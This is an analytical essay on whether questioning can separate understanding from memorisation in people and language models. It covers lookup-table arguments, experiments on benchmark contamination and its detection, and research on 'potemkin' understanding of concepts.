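| The universe, using the limit from gravity | 10^120 | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| The universe, using Shieber's rounded-up figure | 10^200 | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
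| A universe with room for 10^1000 times as much again | 10^1200 | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time needed to fetch a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a machine cannot use an entry stored a light year away if the reply is due in a few seconds. Without the rounding up, a table that fills the universe covers 37 seconds of conversation. Counting only the entries within reach cuts this to 27 seconds, and the result no longer depends on the age or size of the universe. Adding the limit from gravity cuts it to 18 seconds.

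The first row of the table is the most useful for an examiner. If a model of that size were a literal lookup table, it would run out of stored answers after about nine words of unpredictable questioning. A model that replies sensibly to a page of questions nobody could have foreseen must be doing something other than looking up answers.

Storing every answer is feasible when the questions are predictable. If an examiner always chooses from 10 possible next questions, a table that covers every eight-question examination needs about 111 million replies. At 500 characters each, they would fit on a 64-gigabyte memory stick. Asking "Why?" after every answer makes the examination longer but hardly any more difficult to store.

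### Could the table be a mind?

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott asks where the table would come from, and thinks people have been too quick to call it mindless. If a team of writers composed every reply, the examiner would in effect be questioning the writers after a delay. Programmers could also generate the table using a program that accurately modelled how a person thinks.

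Such a program would read a question, consult its knowledge, reply, update its knowledge and wait for the next question. Since there are only finitely many possible questions, another program could work out in advance the reply to each possible first question, then to each second question that might follow, and so on until the hour was up. The stored replies would then reflect every effect of the program's knowledge, so the knowledge could be deleted. The result is Block's table, and no step has changed the program's replies. McDermott sees no step at which the program's intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

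This does not quite follow, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald, although no single strand makes the difference. The time limit also hides a difference in ability. A program that solves the problem of the two taps could work out the answers for all 3,600 pairs of times from 1 to 60 minutes and store them in a table. The program and the table would give identical answers within that range, but only the program could answer if the taps took 70 and 80 minutes. McDermott's table is never asked a question like this because the examination ends first. His argument does show, however, that a candidate's stored answers may still be the product of real reasoning done earlier.

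One could also agree with Block that the machine is not intelligent but blame its linguistic behaviour. On this view, the machine does not use language as people do, and its inner workings are irrelevant. The example would then support behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves. A critic might point out, for instance, that a finished list contains nothing about this morning's news. Block replied that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent. He also argued that a robot could in principle store a response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds, and it is hard to see what its behaviour would lack. If the fault did lie in the machine's behaviour, examiners could find it by asking questions.

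### Templates and partial rules

Ruling out a table of stored answers does not establish how a successful candidate produces its answers. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, approaches this question by considering how the resources a program needs grow as the conversation gets longer. Computer scientists distinguish polynomial growth, such as n², from exponential growth, such as 2^n. When n is 400, n² is 160,000, while a table with 2^n entries would not fit in the universe.

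Aaronson argued that a computer could in principle pass a conversational test by using a finite table of stored answers. A critic therefore cannot claim that passing is impossible, and would have to claim that every program that passes needs exponential resources. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it.

If a compact program did pass, we would need to explain how it managed with so little space. Some critics of John Searle, the philosopher who denied that running a program is enough for understanding, say the explanation would have to include abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as a test of whether a program has a mind.

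The idea is plausible for an hour of conversation about anything. It is much less convincing for a tutorial on one problem, because many programs are smaller than a table but still don't understand the problem. In one of McDermott's examples, the examiner gives the name Pradeep and says there will be a question about it later. A literal table needs a separate branch for every name the examiner might have given, while a program that can store the name and retrieve it later needs only one.

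McDermott does not allow the table to use devices like this, because a programmer who adds enough of them is doing AI research. Block was more hopeful, and suggested that a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people, who also get bored and lose track of the conversation. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed a sentence with the word "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It often fooled people briefly, but seldom anyone who set out to test it. McDermott replied that nobody had found a way to shrink the table substantially without solving the hard problems of AI.

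A trained network could contain far better tricks than Weizenbaum's, including templates with slots for the numbers and rules that work for only some of the cases they seem to cover. These are the main alternatives to understanding in a present-day language model, and the storage calculation does not exclude them. The template for the two taps fits on one line and works for every pair of numbers. A thousand questions with new numbers each time would be more than enough to defeat a table with room for nine words, but the template would answer them all correctly and fail only when a question included an open drain. The number of different methods the questions require therefore matters more than the length of the examination.

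Shieber's statistics measure only how often a candidate's replies are sensible, so they do not solve this problem. A candidate with a rule that works in 80% of cases would almost certainly pass an examination of 1,000 random questions with a pass mark of 75%. It would deserve to pass by Shieber's definition, since it can handle more than half of the possible questions. But the other 20% might include every case like the drying shirts, where the candidate has to notice that the rule does not apply. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that passing is not enough for intelligence. Random questions will eventually turn up some cases where a rule fails, but an examiner who has only an hour will usually do better to guess what shortcut the candidate is using and choose a case where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

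## What happens when models known to have memorised a test are questioned further

An examiner has to guess what shortcut a candidate is using before choosing a question that defeats it. Researchers can avoid guessing by giving a language model a known shortcut. They train one copy of the model on a benchmark's questions and answers, and give another copy the same training without them. They then know which copy memorised the test, whereas a tutor doesn't know which students memorised their answers. The argument for questioning assumes that follow-up questions require abilities that memorising answers doesn't provide, and that a candidate without those abilities will visibly fail. Researchers can test both assumptions by interviewing both copies.

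The clean copy is essential as a baseline. Memorising the answers to a science test should neither add to nor reduce a model's knowledge of science, so if questioning works, the deliberately contaminated model should lose its advantage and score about the same as the clean copy. If it scores much lower, the extra training has probably damaged something, and the researchers need to find out what.

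Whether a model counts as "clean" also depends on which kind of contamination is meant. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contains copies of the test questions, from domain-level contamination, where it contains other questions from the same source, such as a different random portion of the same benchmark. Domain-level contamination is like a student practising on past papers, which most teachers would consider ordinary revision.

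### Interviewing Llama 2 about a test it had memorised

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, built an automatic interview in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was both examiner and grader. It works as follows:

1. The examiner and grader models attempt the benchmark questions themselves, and the researchers keep only questions that these models answer correctly.
2. The candidate answers one of the questions.
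3. The examiner reads the answer and asks about it. Its instructions warn that the answer is probably wrong, and tell it to challenge the candidate's assumptions without teaching or commenting.
4. The candidate replies, and the grader marks the reply from 1 to 4 for each of accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, as well as overall.
5. The examiner asks another question based on the conversation so far, and the process continues for up to five rounds. The grader can stop it early, for instance if the candidate wanders off topic or repeats itself.

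The final score is a weighted average in which round i of n has the weight e^(−i/n). In a five-round interview, the first round counts for about 29% of the score and the fifth for about 13%. This weighting brought the scores closer to human ratings, but it gives the least weight to the last round, where the questions depend on the most earlier answers.

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, as the test. They made three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned all three on the same chatbot conversations to teach them to converse. The first version had no additional training. The second was also trained on the test answers during fine-tuning, formatted as questions and replies. The third was trained on the answers before fine-tuning, in an extra round of ordinary training on text.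 Yu and colleagues also interviewed Meta's own chat version of the model for comparison.

| | Clean | Answers added in fine-tuning | Answers added before fine-tuning | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (%) | 52.8 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| Interview score, overall | 66.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 77.9 |
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 75.3 |
| Logic | 62.1 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 75.9 |
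| Relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 90.1 |
| Coherence | 69.2 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 80.2 |
| Conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 | 49.0 | 74.0 |

Memorising the answers raised benchmark scores by 17 and 24 points but did not raise interview scores. The interview ranked the three home-made versions in the reverse order of the benchmark. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on the test taught the models to recall answers but gave them no knowledge they could use elsewhere.

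That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not explain why the contaminated models did worse than the clean one. All three versions started with the same knowledge of science. The separate marks suggest that the extra training also made the models worse at conversation. In the version trained on the answers before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 10.9 points, relevance by 18.8 and conciseness by 21.6. Yu and colleagues report that the contaminated models tended to drift off topic and repeat the same incorrect claims. A tutor would mark a student down for these faults too, even if the student had not memorised anything.

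Meta's chat version shows how much conversational training matters. It beat the clean version by 5 points on the benchmark but by 11.6 in the interview, more than the 10.2 points between the clean version and the one that learned the answers in fine-tuning. So a low interview score could come from memorisation or from less extensive training in conversation. Small differences may also be noise, since the paper reports two interview scores, 77.9 and 74.4, for what appears to be the same chat model.

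A high benchmark score combined with a poor interview score is more informative than either alone. Yu and colleagues found this combination in Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Yi-6B answered 71.5% of questions correctly on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese examination questions, against 50.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but scored only 55.6 in the interview against GPT-3.5's 83.3. They suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen test questions during training. They may be right, but nobody deliberately put the answers in its training data, so contamination is not certain. A small model that knew a lot of Chinese school material but conversed badly would produce similar scores.

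To check GPT-4's grading, three of the paper's authors rated replies from 100 conversations. GPT-4's overall scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their average ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), which is good evidence that it rated replies much as these people did. But the raters saw one round at a time, and the replies came from seven ordinary models, not the contaminated ones, so the result is little evidence of whether a whole interview can identify a memoriser. A more direct check would be to give people the full conversations and ask them which model had seen the test.

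### Looking for memorised text directly

One alternative to an interview is to measure how well a model predicts the text of the test. A model's loss on a passage is high when it gives the actual words low probability. Training on a passage usually lowers the loss, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. Yu and colleagues tried two detectors based on this idea.

The simpler detector compares the average loss on the benchmark's test questions with the average loss on its published practice questions. For the clean model, the two were almost equal, at 3.10 and 3.12. For the model trained on the answers before fine-tuning, they were 2.02 and 3.88, an obvious sign of contamination. But for the model trained on the answers during fine-tuning, they were 3.95 and 4.05, a gap that would be easy to dismiss.

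The other detector, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least predictable words in a passage. An unfamiliar passage usually contains a few surprising words, but hardly any remain once a model has memorised it. Yu and colleagues measured how well the detector separated 200 test questions from 200 practice questions, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 for the model contaminated before fine-tuning and 0.54 for the model contaminated in fine-tuning, compared with 0.53 for the clean model.

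Yu and colleagues think the detectors failed because fine-tuning trains the model only on the reply, which here was a short answer. The model can learn to produce "B" after a question without learning to predict the question's wording. This is a serious weakness, because a model can cheat on a multiple-choice test with memorised answers alone. These detectors also need the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't release, whereas an interview needs only its replies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several families of detectors on newer models that write out long chains of working, and its title suggests that the problem remains.

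### Changing the first question

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, developed a similar interview, but the examiner, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewrites each benchmark question before the candidate sees it. For MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, it replaces a number with a letter or leaves out a detail. In one problem, a two-pound cake takes 1.5 cups of flour, and the candidate must work out how much two five-pound cakes need. The answer is 7.5 cups. In the modified version, the two-pound cake takes y cups, so the answer is 5y and a memorised "7.5" is wrong.

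Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr-7b. They trained some copies on the MATH test questions, alone or mixed with other material, and others only on MATH's practice problems, a different set of school mathematics problems, or both. The table gives the average proportion of problems each group solved.

| | Original questions | Modified questions |
|---|---|---|
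| OLMoE, clean | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| OLMoE, contaminated | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Zephyr, clean | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Zephyr, contaminated | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The paper reports these averages, but the separate results for the four contaminated OLMoE models average 0.73 and 0.11. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. The contaminated models lost almost all of their advantage when the examiner changed the question.

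The scores are for the first answer, before the examiner had given any feedback or asked a follow-up question, so the conversation did not contribute to this result. Kim and colleagues present it as a strength of their interview, but a written test with the same modified questions could produce the same effect. They did not report follow-up results for the contaminated models, so it is unknown whether further questions would have exposed anything else.

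The contaminated models also kept a small lead on the modified questions. General practice does not easily explain this, because some of the clean models had practised on other MATH problems and did no better than the rest. Those models would count as contaminated at the domain level, yet they scored 0.05 for OLMoE and 0.01 for Zephyr. It seems more likely that the contaminated models had retained something about the particular test problems that carried over, such as the steps of a solution. This would be the template grade of memorisation, which still works when a letter replaces a number. For example, a model that has learnt "multiply the flour by five" for the cake problem can answer 5y without being able to work out why.

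The changes also made the questions harder for all the models. In a separate experiment with ordinary models, GPT-4o solved 55.3% of the original MATH problems and 44.4% of the modified ones on its first attempt. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, fell from 39.8% to 25.4%. Part of the fall may be due to stricter marking, because the interview also checks a model's working. Flawed questions may also have contributed, since Kim and colleagues judged about one in ten of the examiner's rewritten questions faulty. A model can therefore lose 10 or more points on changed questions without having memorised the originals, so a comparison with a clean model is needed to show how much of a fall is due to memory.

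### Follow-ups after right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues asked six ordinary models follow-up questions. When a model had solved a MATH problem, the examiner was instructed to find out whether it understood the solution or had reached the answer through memorisation, much as a tutor would with a suspiciously perfect answer. The models answered between 82% and 99% of the follow-ups correctly after solving a problem, and between 7% and 56% after failing one. GPT-4o scored 99% after right answers and 17% after wrong ones, and two of the other models had gaps just as wide.

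The comparison is weaker support for tutorial-style questioning than it appears, because the two groups of models faced different questions. After a right answer, the examiner asked for the reasoning behind a step in the candidate's solution. After a wrong answer, it asked about the concept, interpretation or calculation that had caused the error. A candidate can often answer the first kind of question by repeating part of its solution, but the second kind tests something it has just failed to do.

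On DepthQA, a set of science and technology questions, the examiner asked for additional facts after both good and bad answers. The gap in scores between the two was usually much smaller than on MATH. GPT-3.5 scored 73% after good answers and 64% after bad ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher after bad answers (100%) than after good ones (80%), though it probably gave very few bad answers. Much of the huge gap on MATH therefore seems to come from the choice of follow-up.

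In one of the paper's full interviews, a follow-up revealed faulty reasoning that an examiner could easily miss. Llama 3.1 70B had to explain how to find three positive whole numbers a, b and c from the equations ab = 52, ac = 234 and bc = 72. It divided the second equation by the first and wrote that c/b = 9/4, when it is 9/2. Its next steps led to b² = 32, but it then stated that b = 4 and correctly found a = 13 and c = 18.

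The final numbers are right, but the explanation does not lead to them. The square root of 32 is about 5.7, so the model must have obtained the 4 in some other way, perhaps from earlier in the conversation. With the correct ratio, b² is 16 and b is 4. A tutor who checked the arithmetic would have found the kind of gap that follow-up questions are supposed to expose. But the examiner called the explanation "generally correct", objected to a step it didn't contain, and asked for a clearer version. The model's new version repeated both mistakes.

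The feedback in these interviews also makes certification harder. When a model gave a wrong answer, the examiner offered hints without revealing the solution, and the model tried again. After two rounds of hints, GPT-3.5's score on the modified MATH problems rose from 8.2% to 34.6%, and GPT-4o's from 44.4% to 63.6%. The six models' scores also moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 0.161 to 0.126. Hints can show whether a model improves with help, but they make it harder to tell which models understood the problem to begin with.

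### Changing the question without a conversation

Researchers have also tried to detect memorisation with written variants of benchmark questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic of two kinds of variant. If a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that reasons will change its answer, while one that recalls the original answer will probably repeat it. If the question is only paraphrased, the reasoning model should still answer correctly, but the memorising model may no longer match the question to its stored answer.

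Changing a problem's meaning is a better test than paraphrasing it, because a paraphrase catches only a model that has memorised the exact wording. But if only the numbers change, a model that has memorised the right template will still pass.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled experiment with variants. The researchers trained language models from scratch instead of altering finished ones. They trained each contaminated model on the same large collection of text as a clean one, plus inserted material that included questions and answers from several benchmarks. They randomly assigned each question to appear between 0 and 256 times. This let them compare questions in a model's training data with similar ones that were not, and count how many exposures it took for the model to memorise an answer.

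A single exposure raised accuracy on three benchmarks in the models trained on the smaller collection of text. But memorising some questions mostly did not help with others from the same benchmark, and in a few cases it made performance on them worse. WinoGrande is a benchmark of sentences with a gap and two possible words to fill it, and many of the sentences come in pairs that differ by only a word or two. For example, one sentence might say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because the blank is too large, so the answer is "trophy". The other would say that the blank is too small, so the answer is "suitcase".

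When a model had memorised one sentence of a pair, it did worse on the other sentence than on sentences it had never seen. A candidate who simply did not know the answers would have done about as well on both kinds, so the memorised answer seems to have misled the model. Most likely, the model recognised the sentence and gave the stored answer. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing a case can expose memorisation, and no examiner had to judge whether the model's replies sounded relevant or coherent.

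A change of format had a similar effect. Wei and colleagues showed a model some WinoGrande questions as multiple-choice items, then tested it on them in their original fill-in-the-gap form. The more copies of an item the model had seen, the worse it did on that item. A student who had memorised the answer in one format would surely recognise the question in the other, so an examiner should not assume that a model that has memorised an answer will recognise the question in as many wordings as a person would.

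The evidence is mixed on whether models can recall what they memorised when the wording changes. A Hubble model trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, could not answer the original questions. But a model trained on several paraphrases of invented biographies could retrieve facts about the people in new contexts, sometimes better than one trained on exact copies. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that training them on paraphrased benchmark questions raised their scores on the originals. Changing the meaning of the questions was a better test for memorisation, and lowered these contaminated models' scores by between 9 and 53 percentage points. A popular benchmark question may appear online in dozens of wordings,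 so a model that passes a paraphrase test could still be recalling the answer.

### Variants on models whose history is unknown

Researchers usually do not know what a commercial model has memorised. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six commercial and openly downloadable models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. They chose 100 MMLU questions and asked GPT-4o to write two variants of each, a paraphrase and a version that referred to the main subject indirectly, as a question might mention the emperor who lost at Waterloo instead of Napoleon. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

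Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the 7-point fall to reliance on familiar wording. This may be partly right, but the indirect questions also require an extra step. A candidate who knows a great deal about Napoleon but has forgotten who lost at Waterloo will fail one of them without having memorised anything. The study had no clean model for measuring how much harder the variants were, and the MATH experiment suggests that the difference in difficulty could be large.

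The results for individual models are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect questions, as expected if it relied on wording. But GPT-4o's score rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual, spread-out form of memory, but for such a capable model, a fault in collecting or scoring the answers seems more likely. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average fall of 11.5 points, not 7, although the questions were spread almost evenly across subjects. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so the falls of nearly 20 points in law and ethics could easily shrink in a larger sample.

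The same researchers tested for memorisation more directly by hiding one of the wrong options in a question and asking the model to supply it. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word in 14.2% of 513 questions. This is reasonable evidence that they had seen at least some of the questions, because a wrong option is usually hard to guess exactly. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% is much weaker evidence because it also counts options that the model reproduced only roughly, and questions where it supplied one missing word, which a good reader can often infer from context.

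Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, tried to separate memory from ability with a method called TrinEval. It reduces each question to an entity, an attribute and a context. For the bath problem, these might be "two taps", "time to fill the bath together" and "20 and 30 minutes separately". The new form removes the familiar wording but should keep everything needed to answer. To check this, they gave strong models more than 4,000 questions in both forms. Of the questions a model got right in at least one form, it got about 90% right in both.

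Xu and colleagues also counted an MMLU question as memorised if a model could recite its answer options after seeing only the question. Three older models, each with about seven billion parameters, could do this for 6.5% to 7% of the questions. Unexpectedly, their accuracy on these questions was 47.2% lower on average than on the others, even though most of the memorised questions had been dropped from a harder version of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues conclude that the more a model memorises, the worse it is at solving problems.

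This conclusion is too strong. These questions were not randomly assigned to be memorised, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. A model could also have learnt a question's options without learning which one was correct. Wei and colleagues randomly chose which questions the models saw, and found that seeing a question generally raised accuracy on that question and lowered it only on some changed versions.

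Xu and colleagues estimate that the models had learnt about a fifth of the material by rote (19.6% in one place in the paper, 20.5% in another). They divided a memory score and an ability score into five bands each, making a grid of 25 cells, and counted the questions in the four cells with high memory and low ability. An even spread would put 16% of the questions in those four cells, so the excess is only about 4 percentage points. The pattern was weaker in newer models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 15.76%, slightly below an even spread.

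TrinEval also keeps the original numbers and answer. It might stop a model from recognising the exact wording of the bath problem, but a model that associates two taps, 20 minutes and 30 minutes with "12 minutes" would still pass. Catching that model requires changing the problem so that it has a different answer.

### What a conversation could add

The most convincing signs of memorisation in these experiments came from changing a question, which does not require a conversation. Researchers can write a set of variants, check the correct answers in advance, give every model the same questions and score the replies without judging whether they are relevant or concise. They can also draw the questions at random, which preserves the statistical guarantees that a tutor loses by basing each question on the candidate's previous answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that each round of their interview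 costs about seven times as much as having a model grade a single answer.

A conversation could still help when the examiner does not know which shortcut to look for. Suppose a candidate solves the bath problem and explains that you multiply the two times and divide by their sum. The examiner can immediately ask what happens if the drain is open. A written test would need a drain question for this candidate, a question about drying two shirts for another, and further variants for shortcuts its writers may not have thought of. Questions the examiner invents on the spot are also harder to leak than a published set of variants, which will eventually end up in training data. A conversation can also test whether the candidate's explanation matches what it does next.

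These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but the interview experiments did not measure it. Yu and colleagues questioned contaminated models in conversation but did not compare this with written variants, while Kim and colleagues tested them on variants but did not report the conversation that followed. A better experiment would give the same clean and contaminated models a set of variants, a fixed list of follow-ups, and follow-ups that depend on the model's answers, as three separate examinations of equal length. The examiners and graders would not know which models were contaminated. If the adaptive follow-ups identified the contaminated models more often than the other two examinations did, the conversation would be worth the extra effort.

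The experiment would also need a third model, trained for just as long on the answers to an unrelated test. Any damage this did to its conversation should resemble the damage to the contaminated model, but the third model would not have learned the answers in question. If both models did equally badly in the interview, the examiner would be detecting damage from the training rather than memorisation. If only the contaminated model failed, the result would be much better evidence for tutorial-style questioning, especially if that model kept returning to a memorised answer after the examiner had changed the case.

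No one appears to have published a repeat of Yu and colleagues' interview experiment on stronger models. A repeat would be harder to design than the original. Many questions in benchmarks such as ARC-Challenge are easy for current models, so a contaminated model could pass the interview because it also understood the material. Researchers would need questions that the clean twin could not solve, and would have to plant the answers without damaging the model's ability to converse. Wei and colleagues' method is promising for planting answers in this way, because the inserted material made up at most 0.08% of the training text and they found no loss of general ability. Accidental contamination of a commercial model is probably closer to this than to repeated training on a single test. Such a model would be less likely to ramble, so the examiner would have to find a question on the subject that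 it could not answer.

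## Whether questions that work on people work on models

An examiner needs some idea of what a candidate might have got wrong in order to find a question that a memoriser cannot answer. A tutor usually has one, because students misunderstand a subject in a fairly small number of ways and the tutor has seen most of them. So a tutor can ask half a dozen questions about a topic and reasonably conclude that a student understands the rest of it. It is less clear that an examiner can conclude the same about a language model, which may make mistakes that no student would.

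### Why a few answers are enough for a person

A child who works out 52 − 38 and writes 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. A teacher who suspects this can predict that the child will answer 35 instead of 25 to 71 − 46, but will get 79 − 42 right because it needs no borrowing. Brown and Burton's computer program BUGGY, which diagnosed arithmetic errors, showed that students' mistakes follow systematic patterns, according to *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026).

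Physics teachers use the same regularity in concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the belief that a moving object needs a constant push to keep moving. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) reports that the designers of the first concept inventory, the Force Concept Inventory, recommended it as a tool "to identify and classify misconceptions". A teacher can see from a student's wrong answer which misconception to work on, and a run of right answers suggests that the student has none of the usual ones.

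### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might or might not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The human set, F_h, contains every interpretation people might have, and the model set, F_l, contains every interpretation a language model might have.

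Let F_h be the set of ways people might interpret a concept. A keystone set is a smallest possible set of questions for which only the correct interpretation in F_h gives all the right answers. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have understood the concept.

For a haiku, Mancoridis and colleagues take the correct interpretation to be a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. They give the example of a person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5. Suppose that people make only two other mistakes, which are to accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total, and to insist that the poem be about nature. An examiner could then use two poems:

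| Interpretation | A 5-7-5 poem about a photocopier | A 6-5-6 poem about a frog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Haiku | Haiku |
| The pattern is 5-7-5, but only for poems about nature | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

Only a person with the correct interpretation gets both poems right, so the two poems are a keystone set. Neither is enough alone.

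Two questions are enough only because people misunderstand haikus in so few ways. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to sort 100 poems into haikus and other poems. Two correct answers rule out three-quarters of these and leave about 3 × 10^29. An examiner who knew nothing about how candidates misunderstand haikus would have to ask about all 100 poems.

A model might accept every 5-7-5 poem and also any three-line poem that mentions cherry blossom. It would get the photocopier and the frog right but accept a 4-4-4 poem about cherry blossom. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the Russian story. A model has potemkin understanding when it answers a whole keystone set correctly but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. Each string it misjudges is a potemkin.

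They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. This condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be. A model could misunderstand haikus in ways no person has, and the test would still work if each of those misunderstandings produced a wrong answer to at least one keystone question. But nobody can list every way a model could misunderstand a concept, so researchers have to look for models that pass the keystone questions but fail others.

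Unlike Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding, the framework does not allow for slips. It assumes a candidate has one fixed interpretation, so a single miscounted syllable after a perfect keystone answer counts as misunderstanding.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Defining the concept was the only keystone question. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time.

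Each model then had to classify examples as true or false instances of the concepts, generate new instances that met extra conditions, and edit instances so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the proportion of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for chance. The first figure, 0.55, therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 40% of the generated and edited examples were wrong.

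The failures vary widely by subject. The percentages of wrong answers below are simple averages across the seven models, with the classification figures halved.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at generating examples in game theory, where the extra conditions were strict. One task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and exactly a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so its game theory score for generating examples is based on at most nine answers.

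On psychological biases, models show the opposite pattern, giving good examples but classifying poorly. They had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct. When the psychologists split two to one, the dissenter's answer would also have been marked wrong.

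Some individual failures are harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. An inattentive student might, but a tutor would be surprised to see it in a poem of four short lines.

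### Models that reject their own examples

If a model had a wrong but stable interpretation, an examiner could eventually work out what it was. A model with a 5-8-5 rule for haikus would write 5-8-5 poems and also classify them as haikus. To test for this stability, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of every concept. They then showed each example to the model that had written it, in a separate query, and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

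The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which the paper reports as an incoherence score of 0.22 because it doubles these figures too. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its game theory examples, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues infer that the models' notions of these concepts conflict with one another. They may be right, but a model may also write a bad example by accident and then correctly reject it. A poet who understands haiku can still write a line of eight syllables, count them and cross it out. Detecting errors is part of understanding, and this test can count it as a failure. The test can also miss real misunderstanding, since a model that consistently wrote and judged haiku by a 5-8-5 pattern would get a perfect score.

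They also built an automated test that needs no human marking:

1. The model answers a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly.
2. It writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In a separate query, it grades the answers.

A model that understands the concept should accept its own answers and reject the altered ones. The nine models gave the wrong verdict about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true potemkin rate, because the test does not count cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

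In the paper's illustration of the test, Claude's mistake is in the grading. Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, since their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. But Claude did not accept this answer when grading it.

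Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a grading error like this is still a misunderstanding, since a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. That is fair in this case but less so in others, because they instruct the grader to accept an answer only if all its reasoning is completely correct, and a strict grader may reject a sound answer for one loose phrase. A model may also fail to plant an error when asked to. If it then grades the answer as correct, the grade is right but the test records a potemkin. The 31% is therefore not strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding, although some of it surely reflects real misunderstanding.

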